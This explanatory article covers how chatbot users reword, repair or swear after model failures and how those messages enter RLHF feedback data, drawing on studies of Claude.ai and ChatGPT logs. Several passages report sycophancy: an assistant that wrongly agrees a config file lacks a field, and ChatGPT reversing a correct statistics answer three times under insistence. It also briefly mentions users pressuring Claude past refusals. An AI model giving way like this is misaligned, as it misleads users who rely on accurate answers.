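# How users change their prompts when AI models fail, and what that does to feedback data

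## What are feedback data, and how could users' wording affect them?

Feedback data are records of how people judge the answers of a language model, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies use these records to compare versions of a model and to train new ones. Some judgements come from paid raters, and others come from ordinary users, who click a thumbs-down button, reword a request that went wrong, complain, or leave. Users also change how they write when a model fails them, and the changed wording can end up in the data developers use to build the next model.

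### An example conversation

Suppose a freelance translator records her working hours in a spreadsheet and asks a chatbot for a formula that adds up the hours for March. The chatbot's formula adds up every hour in the sheet. She rephrases the request, asking how to get the total of her March hours. The second formula picks out March but looks for the dates in column A, where she keeps her clients' names, so the result is zero. She types, "WRONG AGAIN. THE DATES ARE IN COLUMN B!!" The third formula looks in column B and seems fine, and she sends nothing more.

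Each message in this conversation, hers or the chatbot's, is a turn, and the text she sends is a prompt. The first two formulas are model failures, which are answers that do not do what the user wanted, whatever the cause. She partly caused these failures by not telling the chatbot where the dates were, and a human assistant might have guessed wrong too. Both failures produce friction, a word that *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses for any event in a conversation that slows the user's progress towards the goal.

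Her second prompt is a reformulation, which restates the same request in other words. Her third is a repair, because it corrects the misunderstanding and supplies the missing column letter. She could also have started the task over, which Shao and colleagues count as a restart, or dropped it and changed the subject, which they count as no recovery.

Tone is how polite, blunt, rude or threatening a prompt is, apart from what it asks. "Sorry, I should have said that the dates are in column B" would have made the same repair in a different tone. The message she sent used capitals and also gave the column letter, so we can't tell from the conversation alone which of them led to the third formula, though the column letter is much more likely. But a user who remembers only that she shouted just before the model succeeded may conclude that shouting worked, and shout sooner next time. A prompt adaptation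 is a change like this in how a user writes, made in response to how a model behaves. It can last for one message or become a habit. If the translator names the column in her first message when she comes back in April, that is also an adaptation, and a more useful one.

Companies store such conversations in deployment logs. The log of this one would contain the words of every turn in order, and probably the language and the model version. It would not show whether the third formula gave the right total. The translator may have pasted it in and finished her invoice, got another zero and added up the hours by hand, or been interrupted before she could try it. The log would look the same in all three cases. Shao and colleagues acknowledge similar gaps in their analysis of conversations with Claude, because users may edit an answer after the session ends and the analysis does not capture users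 who leave the chat to start over.

Lasting adaptation is also hard to see because the failure that caused it is in a different conversation. The April prompt, with its column letter, would look like a well-written first request. Only someone who could connect the two conversations would know that the user added the letter because of the earlier failure.

Feedback records can include information that a text log lacks. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded people's mouse movements while they read a model's answers, and used webcams to estimate where on the screen they were looking.

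### Three kinds of feedback data

To collect preference data, companies pay people, called annotators, to read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other. For example, an annotator can validly compare two wrong formulas and choose the clearer one.

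Developers like paid comparisons because they can write the instructions, choose the prompts and check the work. But the annotator usually did not ask the question. An annotator comparing two formulas, for example, can't try them in the translator's spreadsheet. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators judge isolated requests in an unnatural setting, and that the results reflect annotators' opinions more than users' goals.

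Even so, users' wording can get into paid comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some of Meta's annotators received real users' conversations and judged the latest reply in each. An annotator who received the translator's conversation would read her line in capitals before choosing between, say, a reply that apologises at length and one that just gives the formula. The translator's tone would be part of the context for that choice.

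Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a heart, or a written comment. Most of it is about a single answer, but some products also show a user two answers and ask which is better, so the comparison comes from the person who had the question. According to Lambert, whether a company trains on those choices or only uses them to compare its models varies by product.

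Users seldom rate answers, and a rating leaves out the reason for it. A thumbs-down on the second formula could mean that the formula was wrong, that the explanation was too long, or that the translator was still annoyed about the first one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model at Meta on users' heart reactions. The paper uses the hearts as a practical stand-in for satisfaction and does not claim to measure it. It also calls them "implicit" signals, but they are explicit feedback in the sense used here because users choose to click them.

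A rating can also give the developer the text of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation connected with a rating, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. A single rating from the translator would therefore make all three of her prompts available to the developer, including the capitals.

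Implicit feedback is a judgement that someone infers from what the user does next. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts users' follow-up messages into praise and four kinds of dissatisfied response. A dissatisfied user may rephrase the request, say that the answer is wrong, point out the error and how to correct it, or ask for missing information. The translator's second prompt rephrases her request, and her third points out an error and how to correct it. Developers can also look at behaviour without reading the messages, such as whether the user keeps chatting or comes back the next day.

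These reactions are attractive as data because users produce many of them without being asked. Researchers outside the companies can study them, mostly in two public collections that Liu and colleagues also use. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors try out models and vote on the answers. Someone testing a chatbot may react differently from someone using it to meet a deadline, so a finding from one collection may not hold in the other.

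Inferring feedback from users' reactions can also introduce errors. Liu and colleagues assume that a reaction concerns the most recent answer, which they list as a limitation of their study, but "WRONG AGAIN" refers to two answers. Some reactions don't indicate a fault in the answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, although the first recipe met the original request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless dispute the view, which they attribute to Liu and colleagues, that such feedback is too noisy to be very useful.

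Users' actions are no easier to interpret than their words. Nie and colleagues tested whether a user writing again within ten minutes is a sign of a satisfying reply. That is a reasonable guess for a product meant for entertaining conversation, but it fails for the translator, who wrote again at once after both wrong formulas and stopped writing after the one that may have been right.

### How feedback trains a model

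People can judge only a tiny share of the answers a model produces in training. Developers therefore use feedback to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. It is usually a language model with a small added component that lets it output a single number for a prompt and answer.

Lambert describes the standard way to train a reward model on human comparisons. The reward model scores both answers in a pair, and training then adjusts its internal settings so that the answer the human chose scores higher than the one the human rejected. The adjustment is large if the order was wrong and small if it was already clearly right. After many pairs, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A higher score means that people would probably prefer that answer to the other, whether or not it is true.

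A thumbs-up or a heart rates one answer without comparing it to another. Han and colleagues trained their reward model to predict how likely an answer was to receive a heart, and used that likelihood as the score. Written complaints need more work before they can be used for training, and a language model usually reads them first.

Developers then use the scores to train the main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers normally combine several signals, such as helpfulness, safety and users' reactions, and the weight they give each one affects the result.

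Feedback matters even when nobody trains a model on it. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their usage patterns. Han and colleagues recommend using their reward model similarly, as one of several checks that can hold back an update users would like less.

A user's words can play two roles in feedback data. They are part of the prompt that a reward model receives along with an answer, and they can also be evidence that the previous answer was bad. The translator's third message is both. A developer who removes it from the data as abuse also loses the column letter, which explains why the third formula was better than the second.

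### A possible feedback loop

Put together, these practices allow for a loop:

1. A model fails to do what users want.
2. Users change how they write, within the conversation or for good.
3. The changed messages, and the reactions that go with them, enter the feedback data.
4. Developers train or test the next model on those data, and users adapt again to whatever that model does.

The loop could improve later models if failures teach users to make clearer requests, for example by naming the column they mean. It could also do harm if the data fill up with habits that suited an old model's faults, or if the reward model treats a user's style as a judgement of the answer. Or its effect could be negligible. The outcome depends on every step in the loop, and the evidence for the steps differs in kind and strength. For example, proof that users swear at chatbots would not show whether developers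 train on those messages or, if they do, what the model learns from them.

For the first step, a log is better evidence that a user was displeased than that the model failed. Users complain about some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, so someone has to check the answers independently. The second step is easy to observe within one conversation. Lasting habits are harder to observe because a researcher has to follow the same people over time and separate their reaction to the model from the effects of ordinary practice and from changes in the tasks they bring. Jin and colleagues make the plausible forecast that users will behave differently as models improve, and will offer more feedback once they know that models learn from it.

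Most of the evidence on the third step comes from companies' own documents. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, though their policies often left out essential details of the practice. Terms change, and they differ between customers. According to its current page, Anthropic ordinarily needs the user's permission to train on chats, while OpenAI excludes business customers unless they opt in. Companies also don't necessarily train on every conversation they have permission to use. Nie and colleagues describe privacy and safety filters, the removal of near-duplicates, and quotas that adjust the mix of the remaining data. These steps may remove an angry message before training.

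Their account does establish that a large company has repeated the full cycle of release, logging, annotation, training and new release many times. Developers have a technical reason to keep repeating it. Lambert explains that feedback on a model's own recent answers, or on those of a closely related model, is better for training it than feedback on some other model's answers. Old data therefore become less useful, and developers keep collecting new data that reflect users' current habits. Those habits can still change faster than the data. When users' prompts come to differ from those in the training set, there is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data the model learned from and the data it receives in use.

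None of this isolates the effect of users' adaptation, which the fourth step requires. The direct test would be to train two models in the same way, one on data that include the adapted messages and one on data that leave them out or correct for them, and then compare their answers to the same requests.

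## What do people do when a model gets it wrong?

People changed how they spoke to computers in response to errors long before chatbots existed. In the 1990s, when a speech recogniser (a program that turns speech into text or commands) misheard people, they tended to hyperarticulate, slowing down, adding pauses and pronouncing each word with exaggerated care.

In *Modeling hyperarticulate speech during human-computer error resolution*, Oviatt, Levow and colleagues (1996) used a simulated recogniser and introduced deliberate errors, more often for some speakers than others. This let them compare how the same person said the same words just before and just after an error. Chat logs rarely allow such a clean comparison, because users tend to change a request's content along with its style. *Linguistic adaptations during spoken and multimodal error resolution* (1998) reports that people who repeated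 a phrase word for word stretched its sounds and pauses, and more often ended on a falling pitch.

*Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialog* (Levow, 1998) found that users' attempts to speak more clearly after a recognition error made another error more likely. A likely reason is that developers had trained recognisers mostly on natural speech, so exaggerated pronunciation was a distribution shift.

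Exaggerated speech did not cause problems for every recogniser. *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections* studied people who had been led to believe they were correcting a dictation program's errors. They hyperarticulated during the corrections but also beforehand, when nothing had gone wrong yet, so they seem to have brought the habit with them. The effect on error rates was fairly small, and one commercial program, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, did slightly better on the exaggerated speech.

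When a language model gets something wrong, users change their wording. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked whether people without AI expertise could steer models such as GPT-3 by writing instructions in ordinary language. Their short answer, in the paper's subtitle, is that they "Try (and Fail)". People often write prompts by trial and error, and they keep phrases that once seemed to help, such as "think step by step", without knowing why they helped.

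### How often do conversations run into trouble?

The most detailed counts for current chatbots come from Shao and colleagues at Stanford University. They studied 249,834 conversations, which Anthropic drew at random from its website Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample covers free and paid consumer accounts but excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where the model carries out longer tasks more independently.

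The researchers wrote questions about these conversations, and Anthropic ran the questions through Clio, its tool for studying how people use Claude without exposing individual chats. Clio uses a language model to read each conversation and answer the questions, then groups similar answers into clusters. The researchers received the clusters, with a description and size for each, but never read the conversations themselves.

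Before the main run, the researchers tested each question on ten conversations from WildChat, the public collection, and compared a Claude model's answers with their own. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until all the answers matched. This perfect match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because they tuned the questions on the same few conversations they used to check them. They could not check any labels against the actual Claude.ai conversations, and they expect some are wrong.

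One question was whether the conversation contained any friction, and the answer was yes for 49.7% of conversations. Friction included wrong answers and failed attempts, but also misunderstandings, disappointed expectations and rounds of clarification, so Claude did not necessarily fail in half of its conversations. A conversation could count even if Claude got it right after some back-and-forth about what the user wanted.

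Both sides contributed to the friction in 42.0% of the conversations that had it, typically because the user left something out and Claude guessed wrong, as with the translator's missing column letter. Claude alone was the source in 38.6%, mostly because it could not do what the user asked (28.5%) and less often because it made something up (8.3%). The user alone was the source in the remaining 19.4%, nearly always because the request was incomplete. These shares deserve some caution because Anthropic's own tool divided the blame between Anthropic's chatbot and its users.

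Incomplete requests plausibly cause much of the trouble. On a six-point scale of how precisely users worded their requests, the most common score was 2, meaning a general direction that lacks precision. Users were more precise when more was at stake, but only by about a fifth. Conversation length increased much more, from an average of 6.5 turns for trivial tasks to 12.4 for those with serious and irreversible consequences. A long conversation can therefore mean that the user cares about the result, so a developer who treats length as a sign of failure would sometimes be wrong.

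### Repairing, rewording and starting over

For each conversation with friction, Shao and colleagues also asked what the user did about it, then sorted the descriptions by hand into the categories below.

| Response | Examples | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Correcting Claude's answer, or pasting in a text that it could not open | 49.7% |
| Reformulation | Trying the request in other words, or sending a screenshot instead of a link | 22.3% |
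| Restart | Beginning again within the same chat | 0.8% |
| Everything else | Asking a clarifying question, accepting the answer and moving on, or changing the subject | about 27% |

Friction occurred in 49.7% of all conversations and, coincidentally, users tried a repair in 49.7% of those, or about a quarter of all conversations. Repairs were more than twice as common as reformulations. This matters for feedback data because a repair usually contains something the first prompt did not, such as a missing fact or the location of the error.

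As well as rewording, the reformulation category includes changes in how users provided the material, such as uploading a file after Claude failed to open a web address. In those cases, the original wording may have been fine.

The paper also divides responses into active ones, where the user tries to solve the problem, and passive ones, where the user leaves it to Claude or drops it. Users responded actively in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Hostile responses can be active or passive. One active cluster contains users who tried to push Claude past a refusal by claiming urgency or authority, describing their emotional stakes, or applying social pressure. A passive cluster contains users who sent curt commands or vague complaints and expected Claude to work out what was wrong. The translator's line in capitals would count as active because it names the column. "WRONG AGAIN" by itself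 would probably count as passive, although the tone is the same.

Shao and colleagues measured tone with a separate question and found rudeness in 0.9% of all conversations. That label applies to a whole conversation, so it does not show whether the rudeness came before or after a failure.

Giving up is the hardest response to count. Users visibly rejected what Claude had written in only 1 to 2% of conversations, but the logs don't show how many others left dissatisfied without saying so. The 0.8% figure for restarts may also be too low, since it excludes users who tried again in a new chat.

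### Which responses go with better outcomes?

Clio's model also labeled the friction in each conversation as productive, unproductive or mixed. Friction is productive if it leads to a clearer request, better understanding or a better answer, and unproductive if it only wastes time. Shao and colleagues illustrate the labels with conversations from WildChat. In one, the assistant misread an abbreviation, then did the task after the user explained it, so the friction was productive. In another, a user asked how to say "I'm hungry" in Thai and questioned the answer. The correction brought out some useful information, but the assistant then contradicted itself about the terms, so the friction was mixed.

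Friction ended productively in 61.8% of the conversations with a repair, and in 67.1% of those in which the user asked questions to check for a misunderstanding. The share was higher still for some narrower strategies: 81.5% when users challenged Claude's reasoning, 80.3% when they asked for something simpler, and 76.8% when they corrected a factual error.

Rewording did worse, with unproductive friction in 19.8% of cases when users changed only the wording of a request and 40.4% when they reworded a request after removing an image. These are rates of bad outcomes, while the figures for challenges and corrections are rates of good ones. There is also a mixed category in between, so comparing 81.5% with 19.8% doesn't show that a challenge is four times as likely to work.

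The figures also don't show that a user who now rewords would do better to argue, because people choose a response that fits the problem and their own knowledge. Someone who challenges a chain of reasoning has usually spotted a flaw in it and so already knows part of the answer, while someone who only rewords may have no idea what went wrong. And if Claude can't see an image, neither rewording nor arguing will supply what was in it. To find out which strategy works best, researchers would have to show users the same failure and assign their responses at random.

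The apparent success of a challenge can also be misleading, because a model that gives way to the user can look as if it is making progress. In one WildChat conversation in the paper's appendix, a user asked whether the configuration file for a browser extension needed a name field. The assistant agreed, apologised for the oversight and wrote a new version, although its own explanation had just listed a name field in the old one. The user then reported that the file still did not work. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A model that labels conversations from the text alone may not always detect it.

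The results suggest that users can correct a model without having a bad experience. In a third of the topics that the researchers compared, friction was both common and often productive. These topics included software debugging, music and brand identity design, and they accounted for 40.8% of the tasks with serious consequences. In design work, people often discover what they want by rejecting a draft. A developer who scored each rejection as a failure would penalise the model for taking part in an ordinary creative process.

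### Do frustrated users come back?

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what keeps people using a chatbot and what drives them away. It is based on the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 36 undergraduates at a public university in the northeastern United States, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logs, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

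Two researchers read 1,882 of the messages and developed 42 categories, including frustration, prompt revision and apologies by ChatGPT. GPT-4o then gave every message one label. It agreed well with human coders on the five broad groups of categories, but the paper does not report a separate figure for frustration. Because each message got only one label, a message that expressed anger and added a missing detail had to count as one or the other.

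The researchers then tested whether the mix of messages in one week predicted how much a student used ChatGPT in the next. Frustration was among the strongest negative predictors. A count of frustrated messages one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much the counts typically vary) predicted about 12 fewer interactions the following week, with the other counts held equal. Prompt revision and statements by ChatGPT that it was unable to do something were slightly stronger negative predictors, while wrong or inconsistent answers were a weaker one. Apologies by ChatGPT were the strongest predictor overall, associated with about 31 more interactions.

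Ammari and colleagues conclude from this that students value having a failed exchange put right, beyond getting the correct answer. The numbers are weak evidence for that. ChatGPT tends to apologise when a student complains, so weeks with many complaints will also have many apologies. A regression has trouble separating the effects of two counts that rise and fall together, so its estimates for a single complaint or apology are unreliable. The count also treats all apologies alike. In one 91-turn debugging conversation, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns but never produced working code, and the student eventually gave up.

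Another explanation is coursework, which the paper partly acknowledges when it mentions heavy assignment periods. A student who spends a week struggling to get ChatGPT to help with an assignment has less reason to open it once the assignment is in, whether or not the experience put her off. Activity in the logs does follow the academic calendar, with less during the holidays.

A second analysis, of how long each student kept using ChatGPT, seems to conflict with the weekly one. Students who received more wrong or inconsistent answers kept using it for longer, and the paper does not list frustration among the significant predictors. This evidence is weaker than the weekly analysis because it uses 23 kinds of behaviour as predictors for only 36 students, and it treats the last message in each donated history as the end of use, even if the student carried on afterwards. Students with longer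 histories also had more time to run into errors. The safest reading is that frustration often came before a week of lower use, but errors alone did not make these students stop using ChatGPT permanently.

Students in the logs reacted differently to the same kind of obstacle. One asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for a job in a student residence, and ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline. Another student asked ChatGPT to compare two colouring book pages that it could not see. The student replied "dumbass", and the conversation ended.

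A third student may have learned during a conversation of 141 turns that insisting works. Early on, the student insisted on a wrong answer to a statistics question, and ChatGPT reversed itself three times before settling on the student's answer. About a hundred turns later, the student wrote "ur wrong" about a faulty line of code and submitted the same line three times, but ChatGPT correctly kept rejecting it. The student may also simply be someone who argues. Either way, a system that treated complaints as evidence of errors would have recorded three errors in the later exchange, where ChatGPT was right.

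In their second paper, Ammari and colleagues describe a more useful kind of learning. They use the term "repair literacy" for the skill of working out why a model failed and getting past the failure, and argue that students acquire it through use instead of instruction. That is believable, and the logs show that students tried many ways of recovering. But the logs contain no measure of what the students could do beforehand, so they can't show how much the students improved, or whether the students learned more from failures than they would have from ordinary practice.

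### Does politeness wear off?

Users can also become less polite gradually, without an outburst. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) had 1,684 people complete a series of written tasks with an AI system and measured politeness from the wording of their messages. Politeness declined as the session went on, recovered briefly at the start of a second task, and then declined again. It fell faster than in a collection of conversations between people.

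The recovery at the second task is a reason to doubt that failures caused the whole decline. People may open a task with courtesies and drop them once the work is under way. Participants who saw a human face as the AI's picture stayed polite for longer than those who saw a robot or no picture. The researchers randomly varied the picture but did not set out to vary how well the AI answered, so the study provides good evidence that the picture matters but little evidence about the effect of errors.

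The comparison with human conversations is weaker than the comparison between pictures. The human conversations came from an existing dataset, so participants were not randomly assigned to a human or an AI partner, and differences in the tasks or the people could explain some of the gap. The experiment is also fairly old for the field. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ran from May to July 2024 with a single model, which the researchers did not name.

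Frequent AI users were less polite in the raw figures, but after Lazebnik and colleagues adjusted for other differences between participants, daily use was associated with slightly more politeness. Younger participants were less polite overall, so a product that attracts younger users could receive blunter messages even if it didn't fail more often.

Many people are also terse from the start. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) examined 30 conversations in which people followed a recipe with help from a chat assistant secretly played by a human operator. Sixteen of the 30 users wrote in a "hyper-efficient" style, moving between steps with messages such as "next" and rarely saying please or thank you. Seven were consistently polite, and only one user apologised to the assistant. A developer who read short, blunt messages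 as annoyance would have misread more than half of these users, who mostly just wanted the next step.

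## How common are swearing, capitals and threats?

Terse messages are normal on Claude.ai too. Shao and colleagues had Clio's model choose one of five labels for how the user addressed Claude in each conversation.

| Label | Definition | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening words and no acknowledgement of Claude's answers | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, neither notably polite nor impolite | 11.6% |
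| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedged requests or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning language towards Claude | 0.9% |
| Deferential | Excessively polite or apologetic | 0.4% |

"Blunt" here means terse, not hostile. If the translator had typed only "formula for total March hours", her conversation would have counted as blunt. A plain request without a "please" fits the definitions of both blunt and neutral, so the first two figures could easily have come out differently. The figure for rudeness depends less on that distinction. About 2,200 of the 249,831 conversations were rude, and more than six times as many were polite or deferential.

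The 0.9% figure may still be too low. A user who was courteous for ten messages and swore in the eleventh could have been labelled polite or blunt. Anthropic also removed fewer than 5% of the conversations for breaking its usage policies, and those may have been ruder than average.

Errors in the other direction are also possible. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which describes how the company produced the data, warns that a model will judge every conversation if the question requires it, even with little evidence. The tone question had no "can't tell" option. But a one-line request with no clear tone would more naturally be labelled blunt or neutral than rude, so this problem probably affects the rude label least.

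About half of all conversations contained friction, meaning that something slowed the user down. Even if every rude conversation was among these, at most 1.8% of the conversations with friction were rude. A developer who searched the logs for hostile users would miss at least 98% of the conversations with friction.

### A third of American users

A much larger figure, from the analytics platform company Searchable, appeared in the press in November 2026. *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, an article from the local radio station NEWStalk 870, quotes the company's findings that in the past year 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words Americans typed or said to these chatbots were derogatory. The company analysed 8 million volunteered messages from September 2025 to September 2026, according to *Почему не стоит ругать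 чат-ботов и как агрессия ухудшает ответы ИИ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал.

Men used 33% more derogatory language than women. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that users aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24, and that the rate in Nevada was twice that in New Jersey. Younger participants were less polite in the experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues, but both findings can be true because leaving out "please" is different from swearing.

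Searchable is a vendor, and a ranking of the rudest states is good publicity. In 24 Канал's article, the people commenting on the results are a head of content and a head of digital PR. The numbers may still be right, but they are hard to check from the news coverage. None of the three articles explains how Searchable found the people who shared their messages, how many there were, or whether they resembled American chatbot users in general.

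It is also unclear how Searchable decided that a word was an attack on the chatbot. NEWStalk 870 describes the measure as the number of swear words and slurs per 10,000 words. That count could include swearing by a user who complains about "this damn spreadsheet" but is friendly to the chatbot, or by one who wants help with the dialogue in a crime novel.

TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a still higher figure from a survey by another vendor, Tidio, in which most people said they had sworn at a chatbot at least once. That figure covers a lifetime of use instead of one year, and it relies on people's memories. The survey also asked about customer support, where people are often already annoyed about a bill when they reach the chatbot.

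### Can both figures be right?

Shao and colleagues counted conversations and Searchable counted people, so a large share of people can have been rude at least once even if only a small share of conversations are rude. Suppose every conversation has a 0.9% chance of being rude, no matter who the user is. The chance that a user has 45 conversations without being rude is then 0.991^45, or about two thirds, so about a third of users would have been rude at least once.

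Forty-five conversations is a believable number for one person in a year. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults shared over twelve months, an average of about 52 each. With 52 instead of 45, the same calculation gives 37% of users.

But rudeness is very unlikely to be spread so evenly. People use chatbots at very different rates. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use them and roughly a quarter do so daily. If each conversation has a 0.9% chance of being rude, someone who has 5 conversations a year has a 4% chance of being rude at least once, and someone who has 300 has a 93% chance. People also differ in temper, and failures come in clusters, so one spreadsheet problem that the model keeps failing to fix could lead to several rude conversations in an afternoon.

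Every kind of unevenness concentrates the rude conversations among fewer people. Say everyone has 52 conversations a year and 0.9% of all conversations are rude. If a tenth of users were responsible for all the rude ones, about 9% of that group's conversations would be rude. Nearly everyone in the group would be rude at least once during the year, but they would make up only about 10% of all users.

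The even spread therefore gives the highest possible share. With an average of 52 conversations each, at most about 37% of users could have been rude at least once. Searchable's 33% is just below that, but with realistic differences between users, the share should have been well below a third. The most likely explanation is that Searchable used a looser standard. It may have counted a user as rude for a single swear word, while Shao and colleagues' label describes the tone of an entire conversation. The people who shared their messages with Searchable may also have used chatbots more than most, or Claude's users may be less rude than ChatGPT's.

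Searchable's word count also suggests that much of the derogatory language was in conversations that nobody would call rude as a whole. The rate was 19.1 derogatory words in 10,000, or about one in 520. If users type 100 words in a typical conversation, which is only a guess, there would be about one derogatory word for every five conversations. To fit all of those words into 0.9% of conversations, each rude conversation would need about 21 of them. If users type only 50 words, each would still need more than ten.

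For feedback data, the share of conversations is more useful than the share of people, because developers collect conversations. In a random sample, about one conversation in a hundred would be rude by Shao and colleagues' standard, even if a third of the users had lost their temper at some point that year. The share could be higher if the developer collected only conversations with a complaint or a thumbs-down.

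### What sets off the swearing, and how does it end?

Most hostile messages seem to be reactions to something the chatbot did. 葉 reports that in Searchable's data, 52% followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or made-up answer, or a misread request. Another 8% came after the chatbot refused a request on safety grounds, which also counts as a model failure, or lectured the user, bringing the total to about 60%.

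The other 40% or so had some other cause, which 葉 does not describe. A developer who treated every insult as a report of a bad answer could therefore be wrong quite often. Some users in the 60% may also have been mistaken about the answer.

Searchable also compared how complaints turned out. According to 24 Канал, 31% of complaints with profanity were resolved by the end of the conversation, against 41% of calm, clear corrections. Errors remained unfixed in 35% of the profane cases and 24% of the calm ones. This leaves about a third of each group in neither category, perhaps because the chatbot fixed only part of the problem or because the outcome was unclear. (葉 gives 24% and 35% as the rates of success with and without insults, but these look like the figures for unfixed errors, attached to the wrong groups.)

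Caddy (2026) covered this research in *Stop swearing at ChatGPT*, whose headline suggests that rudeness could be making answers worse. That is possible, but the same gap could appear even if tone had no effect, because people are more likely to swear about hard problems. As an invented example, suppose that chatbots fix 61% of easy problems and 21% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. If half of the calm corrections but only a quarter of the profane complaints are about easy problems, then 41% of the calm corrections and 31% of the profane complaints will succeed, the same rates that Searchable found.

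Such a difference in difficulty is reasonable to expect, because people often start swearing after several failed attempts, and by then the chatbot has solved most of the easy problems. The translator typed in capitals only because two formulas had failed. If the first had worked, her conversation would have been calm and successful, but her calm tone would not have caused the success.

The two groups of messages probably also differ in content, since a message full of swearing may contain none of the useful detail found in a calm, clear correction. Angry users may also leave before the chatbot can try again, and they may be less likely to confirm that an answer worked. Either would make profane complaints look less successful in the logs. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers have to send models the same request in different tones, such as "The dates are in column B" with and without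 an insult.

### Capitals, threats and coding tools

There appears to be no published rate for capitals or threats in ordinary chatbot use. Shao and colleagues' tone question has no label for either, or for swearing as such. The closest thing in their study is a cluster of users who put pressure on Claude after a refusal. That pressure may have included threats, but they don't report how many conversations the cluster contains. The measure that NEWStalk 870 attributes to Searchable covers only swear words and slurs, so it would not count a message such as "FIX IT NOW OR I CANCEL MY SUBSCRIPTION".

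The data on threats may also be incomplete because Anthropic redacted or removed some groups of conversations before sharing the results. Together, these groups covered 4.28% of the conversations it reviewed for the Stanford team. Anthropic says it redacted only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. If threats are one of the methods that work, those descriptions would have included some of the evidence about them.

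Any company with the logs could easily count capitals, but it would have to exclude text that is normally capitalized, such as spreadsheet functions like SUMIFS and many database commands, abbreviations and pasted headings. Threats are harder to count. "I'll lose my job if this is wrong" puts pressure on the chatbot without threatening it, and a threat to switch a chatbot off may be a joke. A researcher would have to decide whether to count such cases before the rate could mean much.

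Hostility is probably more common in coding tools, because their users may watch a model fail repeatedly at a long task or damage work that was fine before. There is little public evidence on this. Shao and colleagues' sample excludes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but its appendix gives no figures on tone. Those conversations came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, so even a tone count from that sample would leave out business customers. The 0.9% applies to chat, and the rate for programming could be very different.

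### Anthropic's rule against abuse

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company announced the change on 8 October 2026, and according to 葉 it took effect on 12 November. The rule appears in a list of cruel and abusive conduct that also includes bullying people and promoting self-harm. It covers Anthropic's own apps and other companies' products that run on Claude, so it also applies to someone who insults a shop's customer-service assistant built on Claude.

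Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, explains that the rule targets extreme and deliberate abuse, and that users may still express frustration, criticise answers, disagree with Claude and test it. The translator's message in capitals would not come close to violating it. But the clause doesn't define "sustained" or "needless", and some cases would be hard to judge. For example, a user who insults Claude in ten consecutive messages, after ten wrong answers, has been abusive for a while but might reasonably say that the errors provoked it.

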